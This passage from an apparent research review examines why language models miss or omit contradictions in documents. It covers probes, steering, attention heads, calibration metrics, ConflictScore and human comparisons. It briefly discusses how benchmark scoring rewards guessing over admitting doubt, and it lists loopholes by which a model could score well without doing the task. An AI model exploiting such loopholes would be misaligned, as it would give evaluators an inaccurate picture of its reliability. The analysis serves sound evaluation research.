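The second hypothesis predicts that a conflict is readable early on and then fades. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, found a similar pattern in models that were very bad at recognising contradictions. They tested 18 variants of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek models with up to 9 billion parameters. In one kind of item, the premise was "Alice is married to Bob", and the model had to decide whether "Alice is married to Alice" followed from it or contradicted it. On the largest set of items, seven models never recognised a contradiction, and another five did so less than 1 percent of the time.

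Llama 3.2 1B gave the wrong answer to all 4,957 supposed contradictions in one set, but about two fifths of these were not real contradictions. In one example, A is next to B, B is next to C, and the question is whether A is next to C. The premises don't settle this, since three people at a small round table all sit next to each other. But Llama also missed all 2,869 items in which someone was married to themselves or had a similar relation to themselves.

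Yuan and Vlachos then trained a probe on the model's early layers to predict whether its answer would be right. The probe was wrong less than 1 percent of the time on those layers, but 86 percent on the late ones. In the late layers, by the probe's measure, the contradictions resembled statements that followed from the premise. This could mean that the model registered the contradictions and then lost that information.

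At least two other explanations are possible. Yuan and Vlachos caution that late layers may encode the same information differently. Training a new probe on the late layers would better test whether the information was gone. The early probe may also never have detected contradictions. The model said "follows" almost every time, so predicting its mistakes only required telling two groups of sentence patterns apart. A repeated name, as in "Alice is married to Alice", is easy to spot without any information about what marriage means.

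ContextConflict reports a similar result for implicit logical conflicts, which became less readable in Llama 3.1 8B's final layers. But those layers prepare the next word of the answer, so information may fade there because the model has already used it.

### When one side outweighs the other

The third hypothesis has the most experimental support, though it also comes from small models. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, gave four Qwen3 and Llama 3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters sets of examples that followed a hidden rule, such as adding two numbers. Changing one example to follow another rule, such as multiplication, lowered accuracy by an average of 16 percentage points. Accuracy still fell when seven of the eight examples followed the right rule.

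When the altered example turned a right answer into a wrong one, the new answer usually followed the altered rule (81 percent of the time for Qwen3 4B and 71 percent for Llama 3.2 3B). The models had represented both rules, since probes could decode them from the early and middle layers.

To see when the models chose between the rules, Jiao and colleagues used the logit lens, which converts the hidden state of a middle layer directly into word probabilities, as if that layer were the last. Both rules had low probabilities until the late layers, where they rose together. In one of the last layers, the right rule had a probability of 39 percent and the altered rule 22 percent. With no altered example, the figures were 53 and 0 percent.

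*Memory vs. Context?* reports a similar pattern for conflicts with prior knowledge. It used the logit lens on prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about Poland's capital. Across the model families it tested, the answer from the text and the answer from memory separated clearly only in the second half of the layers. The lens is less reliable in early layers, which may hold an answer in a form that does not convert directly into words. The models may therefore have chosen between the answers earlier than these results suggest.

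Besides reading hidden states, Jiao and colleagues looked for attention heads (the components that draw information from earlier tokens) that seemed responsible for the errors. Some heads in the early and middle layers focused heavily on examples in certain positions. Others in the late layers lowered their support for the right rule when one example broke it. Disabling five to ten heads of either kind usually improved accuracy, while disabling random heads lowered it.

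This shows that the heads contribute to the problem, but they may account for only a small part of it. In their best settings, two of the four models improved by over 10 percent, the figure given in the paper's abstract. Qwen3 4B improved by less than 2 percent in every setting.

### The pull of the first piece of evidence

The position of evidence is one thing that could affect a model's summary more than a conflict does. Yang and colleagues estimated how much each piece of evidence contributed to a summary by checking how well different subsets of the evidence predicted it. In Llama 3.1 8B's summaries of ambiguity items, the first piece contributed 69 percent. These items have about three pieces on average, so an equal share would be about a third. The first piece still contributed 59 percent after they shuffled the evidence, which suggests that position mattered as well as content.

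The estimates come from a small language model, but they agreed with human ratings about as well as two human raters agreed with each other. A more important limitation is that the summarised items mostly don't contain strict contradictions. The results show that models use sources unevenly, which could also lead them to neglect one side of a real contradiction.

Yang and colleagues traced the same bias in the hidden states and tried to correct it by steering, which means adding a fixed list of numbers to the hidden states while the model writes. Their method has four steps:

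1. Run the model on each piece of evidence separately, record the hidden states at the last token and average them. This average, μ, represents a neutral reading of the evidence.
2. Run the model on all the evidence together and record the hidden state, c. It usually lies closer to the state for the first piece than to those for the others.
3. Average μ and c over a fifth of the items, subtract the second average from the first, and scale the difference to a length of 1. The result, u, points from the biased reading towards the neutral one.
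4. Add u to the hidden state at every step of the answer.

The table shows the effect on accuracy for the first three types and on imbalance, where lower is better, for the other three.

| Type of conflict | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B, steered | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-20b, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inferential (% right) | 24.8 | 37.0 | 35.7 | 45.7 |
| Misinformation (% right) | 27.5 | 35.4 | 51.8 | 56.0 |
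| Temporal (% right) | 19.5 | 38.7 | 63.2 | 64.1 |
| Ambiguity (imbalance) | 41.5 | 30.8 | 39.8 | 28.8 |
| Granularity (imbalance) | 34.4 | 25.8 | 21.8 | 24.0 |
| Perspective (imbalance) | 36.9 | 27.7 | 34.5 | 32.0 |

Steering improved every score except gpt-oss-20b's on granularity. The largest gain was Llama's on temporal conflicts, where accuracy nearly doubled from a very low level.

Yang and colleagues take the gains as causal evidence that the bias lies in the hidden states. But another form of steering, which makes the model rely more on the whole text and doesn't target position, produced 54 to 79 percent of Llama's accuracy gains. Much of the improvement may therefore have little to do with the first piece of evidence.

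Yuan and Vlachos give another reason to be careful with such gains. They built a steering vector from the difference between hidden states for right and wrong answers. When they applied it only to contradictions, the four models they steered identified every one. When they applied it to statements that Llama 3.2 1B already classified correctly, accuracy fell from 99.6 to 40.4 percent, because the model now called many of them contradictions too. The vector had made the model more likely to answer "contradiction" without improving its ability to recognise one.

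The ContextConflict vector does not use the right answers, so it can't have this exact fault. It could still push a model towards a particular reply, such as "uncertain", that happens to be right more often on these items. Applying the vector to versions of the items without a conflict would test this.

### Attention heads for text and for memory

When a document contradicts a model's prior knowledge, the hidden states have to carry two answers. A 2024 study proposed that some attention heads carry the answer from the text and others the answer from memory. If so, engineers could make the model follow one source by switching off the heads that carry the other answer. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) reproduced the basic finding that strengthening or weakening certain heads changes how often a model gives each answer.

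In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) found that the same attention head can push a model toward a false claim in one prompt and away from it in another. They switched off individual heads in Gemma 2B while it answered questions about capital cities. When the prompt contained a single false sentence, switching off any one of four heads made the model more likely to follow it, by 11 to 18 percentage points. When the prompt contained a persuasive passage making the same kind of false claim, switching off two of those four heads, one at a time, made the model less likely to follow it, by 13 and 17 points.

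A head's role therefore depends on what the earlier layers pass to it, so changes to several heads can interfere with each other. When given persuasive false passages, Gemma assigned the correct answer a probability of 3 percent. Changing the single most helpful head raised this to 12 percent, and changing the top three raised it to 24 percent, but changing the top ten raised it to only 14 percent.

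To reduce this interference, Li and colleagues ran the model twice, saving the outputs of a few reliable heads in the first run and adding scaled copies of them in the second. On six open models, all released by 2024, this generally worked better than switching heads off, and it could make the model favour either the text or its memory. The method doesn't determine which of the two is right, so someone still has to choose which to favour.

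### The same score from different rules

A mechanism found in one model may not exist in another, even if both give the same answers. Liao and Liang (2026) showed this in *Shortcut Before Circuit* with 75 very small models (26 million parameters each) trained on artificial documents. The documents consisted of arbitrary symbols, but they worked like a record that gives a parcel's address as Mill Lane three times and later as Hill View once. The right answer was always the latest value.

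In every training document, the latest value was also the rarest, so a model could get the same score by learning to choose either the latest value or the rarest. All 75 models reached at least 99.9 percent accuracy. To find out which rule they followed, Liao and Liang edited the test documents. In the parcel example, the edit would keep the first mention of Mill Lane and change the others to Hill View, so that Mill Lane would become the rarest address while Hill View remained the latest. If a model relies on rarity, the edit should make it more likely to answer Mill Lane.

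For each of 25 combinations of repetition and distance, the researchers trained three models that differed only in their random seed. In one combination, the edit shifted the odds towards the old value in 9.8 percent of documents for one model, 47.7 percent for another and 97.7 percent for the third. In 13 of the 25 combinations, the models differed by more than 30 percentage points.

How quickly models learned to look up values was much more consistent. They took an average of about 4,200 to 6,100 training steps, depending on the seed, when old values were repeated three times, and about 400 when they were repeated twelve or more times. Before they learned to do this, many relied on the shortcut of copying whatever value stood a certain distance from the end.

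One model switched rules late in training while its accuracy stayed at 100 percent. The edit shifted the odds towards the old value in 23 percent of documents at step 6,000 and in 86 percent at step 12,000.

In natural text, the latest statement is not always the rarest, so models have more evidence about which to favor. But the two coincide often enough that training may not fully determine which one a model learns to favor. This could help explain why models differ so much in their preferences for early, late or repeated statements. It also means that researchers should look for a mechanism in several training runs before treating it as general.

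### Rewards for a single answer

A model may represent a conflict and weigh both sides correctly but still leave the conflict out of its reply. None of the three hypotheses fits this case well, because the model has not lost the conflict or given it too little weight. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* has some evidence that this happens. Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6 27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro mentioned a conflict more often in their reasoning than in the explanation meant for the user. Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned one more often in the explanation, so written reasoning does not include everything a model has detected.

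Training could encourage such omissions. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that models guess because most tests reward guessing. A typical benchmark gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model has a probability p of being right, its expected scores are:

guess: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

admit doubt: 0

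Guessing is better whenever p is above zero. Developers who select and train models for high scores will therefore tend to get models that guess. Kalai and colleagues propose deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is the confidence a model should have before it answers, and stating this rule in the question. The expected score for a guess becomes:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only if p is greater than t. Suppose a text names two people as a band's only original singer, and a model has no reason to prefer either. Under ordinary grading, naming one of them earns 0.5 points on average, and reporting the disagreement earns nothing. If t is 75 percent, a wrong answer loses 3 points. Naming one singer then averages 0.5 − 0.5 × 3 = −1 points, so the model does better by reporting the disagreement.

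The argument explains why a model would answer rather than decline, but it doesn't fully explain why a model would omit a warning. If the expected answer is "sound", a reply such as "the valve is probably sound, but one entry reports a leak" would usually get full marks, because ordinary grading neither rewards nor penalizes the warning.

Preference training, which could penalise unwarranted confidence, may instead reward it. Developers use this training to reward replies rated highly by people or by reward models, which are trained to imitate people's judgments. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reported that reward models favoured replies that stated high confidence even when the answers were poor. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) showed that the model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely before this training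 and less closely afterwards.

Both results concern confidence in general in older models, and neither shows whether training makes models less likely to mention conflicts. The test with biological hypotheses also showed that newer models are not always overconfident.

Later training also affects which source a model follows, but not in a consistent direction. *Memory vs. Context?* compared models before and after this training. On average, Qwen3 models became 12.7 percentage points less likely to answer from memory when the prompt contradicted it, while the Instruct versions of Ministral 3 became 20.9 points more likely to do so. The Reasoning versions of Ministral 3 became 5 points less likely. The effect depends on what the developer rewarded, so "preference training" is too broad an explanation for a model's choice of source.

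### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation fits some of the four steps in handling a conflict better than others.

| Explanation | Step that fails | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The model never represents the conflict | Finding or noticing | No probe can read the conflict in any layer, and the model also misses it when asked directly |
| The model represents the conflict, then loses it | Noticing | New probes can read the conflict in early layers but not in late ones |
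| Something else outweighs the conflict | Weighing | The conflict stays readable, but repetition or position changes the answer |
| Training discourages the model from mentioning it | Reporting | The model mentions the conflict when the instructions or the scoring favour doing so |

More than one explanation can apply to the same model. For example, attention dilution could prevent a model from representing a conflict in a long file, but the same model might represent a conflict in a short file and still leave it out of its answer.

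Separating the explanations experimentally would require better controls than deleting evidence. Researchers could write four versions of a maintenance file with two entries about the same valve on the same day. In one version both entries say "sound", and in another both say "leaking". In the other two the entries conflict, with "sound" first in one and "leaking" first in the other. All four have nearly the same length, and each word appears equally often in the files with and without a conflict, so a linear probe could not succeed by detecting length or counting a word. Researchers could also test the probe on files in which the two entries concern different valves, to check whether it responds to the conflict or just to the presence of both words.

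If a probe passed these tests, the next step would be activation patching. Researchers run the model on a file with a conflict, replace the hidden states in one layer with those from a matching file without one, and let the model finish its answer. If the answer changes, the model was using something in that layer that differed between the files. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) did this with programs that contained misleading cues, such as one that implied "False" when the program's result was "True". In models such as Qwen2.5 7B, the information that influenced the answer was at first in the changed part of the program, then moved to a few other tokens in the middle layers and to the end of the prompt in the late layers.

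The researchers could then repeat one entry or change the order of the entries while keeping the conflict. If the probe still detected the conflict but the answer followed the repeated entry, repetition would have outweighed the conflict. Finally, they could ask the same question with and without an instruction to mention disagreements. This last test also works on commercial models. When Östling and Kurfalı stopped telling GPT-5.2 to answer with only a name, its answers suggested that at least some of its failures to mention conflicts occurred at the reporting step.

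## How are these failures measured?

Each of the four steps in handling a conflict needs its own measure, but a model can score well on any of these measures without doing the step properly.

| Step | Measure | Loophole |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Share of decisive passages the model quotes | Quoting the whole document |
| Noticing | F1 for reported contradictions | Reporting a contradiction in every text, if most test texts contain one |
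| Weighing | Change in the model's stated probability, compared with the correct change | Overreacting in some cases and underreacting in others, if researchers report only an average |
| Reporting | Share of answers that mention the conflict | Adding the same vague warning to every answer |

Tan and colleagues close the first loophole by also measuring precision, the share of quoted sentences that really are inconsistent. They also show how finding and noticing are related:

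share of contradictory texts with the right quotation = share flagged × share of flagged texts with the right quotation

GPT-4o flagged 76.3 percent of the ContraDoc texts that contained a contradiction. It both flagged the text and quoted the right sentence in 53.6 percent, or about 70 percent of those it flagged. A test that recorded only its yes-or-no verdicts would have given it full credit for the other 30 percent, which it may have flagged for a bad reason.

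The effect of the second loophole depends on how common contradictions are. A model that always answers yes gets an F1 of 0.67 if half the texts contain a contradiction, and 0.10 if 5 percent do. The loophole listed for weighing applies to the Martingale Score.

### Scoring answers with ConflictScore

The usual check of a model's answer is whether the documents support each claim. "The valve is sound" would pass, because twenty entries support it. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, present a measure that also registers the entry on the other side. It has three steps:

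1. A model splits the answer into atomic claims, the smallest statements that can be checked separately.
2. A model compares each claim with each document on its own and labels the document as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant. A document that supports only part of a claim counts as supporting it.
3. Software calculates two scores, both better when lower. ConflictScore-Count is the share of claims that at least one document supports and at least one contradicts. ConflictScore-Ratio is the average, across claims, of:

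contradicting documents / (supporting documents + contradicting documents)

The two scores can differ greatly when counterevidence is rare. For the answer "The valve is sound", the count score is 1, the worst possible, while the ratio score is 1/21, or about 0.05. Adding more copies of the majority report also improves the ratio score. The count score is therefore better for rare evidence, but it misses claims that every document contradicts, because it only counts a conflict when at least one document supports the claim. Researchers still need the usual check to catch those claims.

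Liu and colleagues validated the labelling step on 2,293 claims, each paired with a set of documents. In 1,280 cases, the set contained a conflict. Gemini 3.5 Flash identified conflicts with an F1 of 0.94, compared with 0.72 for answering "conflict" every time. GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 did about as well as Gemini.

The rate of false alarms in this test is low partly because most of the items without a conflict were easy. In more than 90 percent of them, the claim came with one supporting document and two random documents about other questions, which are easy to dismiss. The other 79 came from web pages about disputed questions, such as whether cats understand human emotions. On those, Gemini raised false alarms in 16 percent of cases and Haiku in 29 percent.

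Liu and colleagues examined 50 of the apparent errors and traced 28 to wrong or noisy reference labels, including outdated answers. Another 11 involved a document that contradicted itself.

They then used the measure to test whether prompts can make models more balanced. Three models wrote short reports from web pages that disagreed. When the prompt didn't mention conflict, 51 to 54 percent of the models' claims had documents both for and against them. An instruction to hedge and consider all perspectives lowered this share by only 1 to 2 percentage points. More detailed rules did little better for two models and raised Qwen3-32B's share from 54 to 56 percent.

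The measure may understate the improvement. A report that attributes each view to its source can be balanced as a whole, but if step 1 splits it into "A reports X" and "B reports Y", each claim may still count as one-sided.

Liu and colleagues also used ConflictScore to help models revise their answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Each model answered from ten search results, checked its answer with ConflictScore and used the feedback to answer again. Accuracy rose by 1 to 4 percentage points in the four models tested, and was 1 to 2 points higher than with a prompt that only encouraged attention to the evidence. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained the most. Where the check found a conflict, the model corrected 37 of 50 wrong answers and changed 5 of 171 right answers to wrong ones.

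Part of the gain may have come from a second attempt, because the comparison prompt gave models only one. Each question also had just two options, so a model that switched from a wrong answer always chose the right one. The feedback can also mislead, because ConflictScore treats all documents as equally reliable. One model changed a correct answer about chewing gum in Singapore after several authoritative-looking pages stated that chewing it is illegal.

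### How an average hides the rare case

A model that doesn't mention a conflict might still signal it through lower confidence. The most common measure of confidence is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort answers into bins by stated confidence, for instance 90 to 100 percent, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that are right. With N answers in total and n in a given bin:

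ECE = sum over bins of (n / N) × |accuracy − confidence|

The Brier score works answer by answer. The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

Lower scores are better on both measures. In an invented example of what expected calibration error (ECE) can miss, a model gives 1,000 answers, all with 95 percent confidence, and 50 of the questions come with counterevidence.

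| Cases | Right answers | Accuracy | Error in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 940 of 950 | 98.9% | 3.9 points too low |
| With counterevidence | 10 of 50 | 20% | 75 points too high |
| All | 950 of 1,000 | 95% | none |

The model is badly overconfident in the cases where a warning matters, yet its ECE is zero, which means perfect calibration. A second model with the same answers but the right confidence for each group would also have an ECE of zero. Their Brier scores differ, at 0.048 for the first model and 0.018 for the second, but each score is an average over all cases, so it doesn't show where the first model went wrong. Calculated separately for each group, the first model's Brier score is 0.01 for the routine cases and 0.72 for those with counterevidence.

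Real models show the same kind of cancellation. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2026) examined twelve language models on four benchmarks. Often, though not in every combination of model and benchmark, the model was overconfident on some kinds of question and underconfident on others. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) examined a program that predicts whether an agent will succeed. The program's overall calibration gaps were 2 and 4 percentage points, but the gap in one group of cases was 14.

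Another measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A model that is equally confident in every answer scores 0.5, no better than chance. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) compared two confidence signals from one small model. The signals looked alike on a calibration diagram, but their AUROC scores were 0.49 and 0.92.

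None of these measures tests directly whether confidence responds to evidence. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, add that requirement. They show a model the same question with different sets of evidence, s and t, and estimate its chance of a right answer from each by sampling many answers. The confidence should then change as much as the chance of being right:

confidence(t) − confidence(s) ≈ chance of being right(t) − chance of being right(s)

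Good calibration does not guarantee that a model's confidence reflects the evidence it has. For example, a model might be right 90 percent of the time with a laboratory result and 30 percent of the time without it. If the two cases are equally common, a model that always reports 60 percent confidence is perfectly calibrated on average, even though its confidence is the same with or without the result.

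Their results also show that a model's Brier score can improve without the model getting better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. On emergency admissions with one of four abdominal diseases, Kimi K2.6 had a Brier score of 0.219 and an AUROC of 0.686. A standard rescaling of its confidence lowered the Brier score to 0.124 but left the AUROC, which measures that ability, unchanged. Training the model on varied sets of evidence improved the Brier score to 0.105 and the AUROC to 0.844. These sets differed in how much relevant evidence they contained and did not include contradictions.

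### Confidence when sources disagree

Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026) measured how confident models are when given contradictory documents, in *When Evidence Conflicts*. They tested six open models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, on 920 yes-or-no health questions, such as whether vaping is harmful. Each question came with a web page that supported the right answer, one that contradicted it, both or neither. The table shows averages across the models.

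| Documents | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4% | 0.151 | 0.665 |
| Correct only | 91.6% | 0.057 | 0.813 |
| Correct, then incorrect | 82.5% | 0.084 | 0.754 |
| Incorrect, then correct | 71.4% | 0.168 | 0.654 |
| Incorrect only | 42.5% | 0.456 | 0.477 |

Adding an incorrect page after the correct one lowered accuracy by 9 percentage points and confidence by about 5, while adding it before the correct one lowered accuracy by 20 points and confidence by only 6. Confidence therefore fell far too little when the incorrect page came first. Reversing the order changed 11 to 25 percent of answers, depending on the model. Qwen3.5 9B stayed well calibrated in both orders, with an expected calibration error (ECE) below 0.04, so not every small model has this weakness.

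When the only page was incorrect, low confidence was a poor warning of a wrong answer. If the models answered only the questions they were surest of, their accuracy fell by 1 to 2 points. Han and colleagues trained a detector for confident mistakes that worked much better, but only when they trained it separately for each arrangement of documents. A version trained on other arrangements did worse than the model's own confidence, and someone with a real question doesn't know which arrangement applies.

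The prompts allowed only "yes" or "no", so the models could not report the disagreement. Allowing them to report it may not be enough. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) let models answer medical questions with "Uncertain", but they almost never did once they were given evidence, even when the researchers had altered the evidence to defy common sense. *EvidentialRAG* (2026) reports that a plain search-and-answer system declined to answer in only 8 percent of the cases where it should have, compared with 68 percent for a system designed to measure conflict.

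The way researchers ask for confidence also affects the result. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) had models rate their confidence in each of four mutually exclusive options. The ratings should total 100 percent, but they totaled between 135 and 243 percent when the user had suggested the answers, and between 198 and 315 percent when the answers appeared as the model's own. A stated confidence of 80 percent may therefore not be a probability.

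### Reasons to doubt a test result

Researchers write most of the contradictions they test. Sami and colleagues cite Schumann and Marx Gómez's review of 46 studies of conflicting regulations, in which 87 percent of the conflict cases were synthetic. Such cases may be easier to spot than real ones. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a benchmark for AI peer review, people rated 50 contradictions that a model had inserted into research papers. They judged that 34 percent did not fit the neighbouring sentences and 8 percent were obviously AI-written.

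A planted set also has an artificial mix of contradictions. Sami and colleagues filled a quota for each of seven types, including reversed obligations, changed numbers and reassigned authority. Detection rates differ by type, so a system's score depends on the mix, and nobody knows the mix in real rulebooks.

CLASH had a higher F1, 0.89 to 0.92, on 52 non-disclosure agreements in which human annotators had already marked the contradictions. But this test removed much of the search, because CLASH was given 12 fixed statements and only had to find clauses that conflicted with them.

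GPT-4 found twice as many of ContraDoc's contradictions when the prompt stated that each text contained one and allowed five guesses, so a score from such a prompt is weak evidence of what a model would report unprompted.

Model judges are another source of error, and the human labels used to check them are less reliable than they appear. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) reports a manual check of errors that models had marked in texts. Even the marks judged correct overlapped with those of human annotators by only 24 percent. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two groups of people marked errors in the same texts, and their agreement with each other was an F1 of 0.34 on the more lenient of two measures. GPT-4o scored 0.19 against one of the groups. Marking exact passages is harder than judging a whole answer, so agreement on whole answers may be higher.

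A judge can also have the same weakness as the model it assesses. Liu and colleagues note that giving the judge all the documents at once is faster but often less accurate, because models merge or overlook contradictory details. Checking one document at a time avoids this but requires a separate check for each claim against each document.

Finally, results age quickly, as Queen and Zou's retest showed, and the table of confidence under conflicting evidence comes entirely from small models.

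### How often people miss contradictions

People miss many contradictions even when looking for them. In *The illusion of knowing*, Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982) told 94 students that some texts contained contradictions and asked the students to find them. The conflicting sentences were always next to each other at the end of the text, and students could reread freely. In one example, a sentence described erratic changes in political opinion and the next explained "this stability".

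| Text | Missed, wording referred back | Missed, wording presented a new point |
|---|---|---|
| One paragraph | 11% | 32% |
| Three paragraphs | 36% | 62% |

Length affected students too. They missed more contradictions when two harmless paragraphs came first. They also missed more when the second of the two conflicting sentences presented its information as a new conclusion ("thus stabilizing political opinions") than when it referred back to something already mentioned. In the hardest condition, 51 percent of students missed the contradiction and rated their understanding of the text as high.

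Some readers resolve a conflict without realising it. *Failures to Detect Contradictions in a Text* (Otero and Kintsch, 1992) found that people who had missed a contradiction often recalled only one of the two statements, recalled neither, or explained the conflict away. Otero and Kintsch attribute this to readers holding too strongly to their overall interpretation or their prior beliefs.

*Validation of illustrated texts* (Frick and Schüler, 2026) gives the most useful figures for comparison because it includes false alarms. In its first experiment, 180 adults read 20 short stories and judged whether each sentence was consistent with what came before. Each story had a consistent and an inconsistent version that differed by one word. For example, two friends see men playing either chess or cards, and later want to return to the chess game. Readers caught 57 percent of the inconsistencies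 and wrongly flagged 4 to 5 percent of the matching consistent sentences.

When a story was inconsistent about which game the men had played, readers asked afterwards usually named the game mentioned first, and only about one in ten answered that the story had mentioned both. Singer and colleagues (2023) found in *Text validation* that readers overlooked almost half of such inconsistencies. When the researchers turned the critical sentences into direct questions, though, readers did as well on the inconsistent items as on the consistent ones. Models similarly do better when asked directly about a conflict than when given an ordinary request.

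These readers were students and online volunteers with little at stake. They are a fair comparison for casual readers, but not for auditors or engineers who check documents professionally.

### What a sound test would contain

A sound test would use matched texts, like the chess and card stories, so that any difference in a model's answers comes from the conflict. It also needs enough texts without a conflict to measure how often the model raises false alarms. If a model raises none on 300 such texts, its true rate is probably below 1 percent. With 30 texts, the same result would only show that the rate is probably below 10 percent. Some contradictions should come from documents already in use. Experts should confirm those contradictions and check the texts without a conflict for errors that nobody planted.

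For each text, researchers would make three requests in separate conversations, so that the model can't take hints from the other requests. The first would be an ordinary open-ended question, to measure reporting. The second would ask whether the text contradicts itself, to measure noticing. The third would ask for the passages about a particular subject, to measure finding. Scoring should give credit for a specific warning, since ordinary grading gives none.

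To measure how well a model weighs evidence, some test items need a known correct answer. A maintenance file could state how often each inspector raises false alarms and which entries are copies. The leak entry should overturn the conclusion in some versions and barely change it in others, so that a model could not do well by always trusting the majority or always trusting the exception. Reordering the entries and adding copies would show whether either change affects the answer when it shouldn't.

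Researchers should report confidence separately for the cases with counterevidence, and include enough of these cases to keep the margin of error small. With 50 cases and an accuracy of 20 percent, it is about 11 percentage points. People should check a sample of the judge's labels, including answers in which the judge found no problem, to find any it missed. Professionals should also read some of the same texts under the same instructions, and researchers should record how long they take. Results vary between runs, so researchers should repeat each one. Models also change, so researchers should name the exact version they tested and publish their materials so that others can test the next model.
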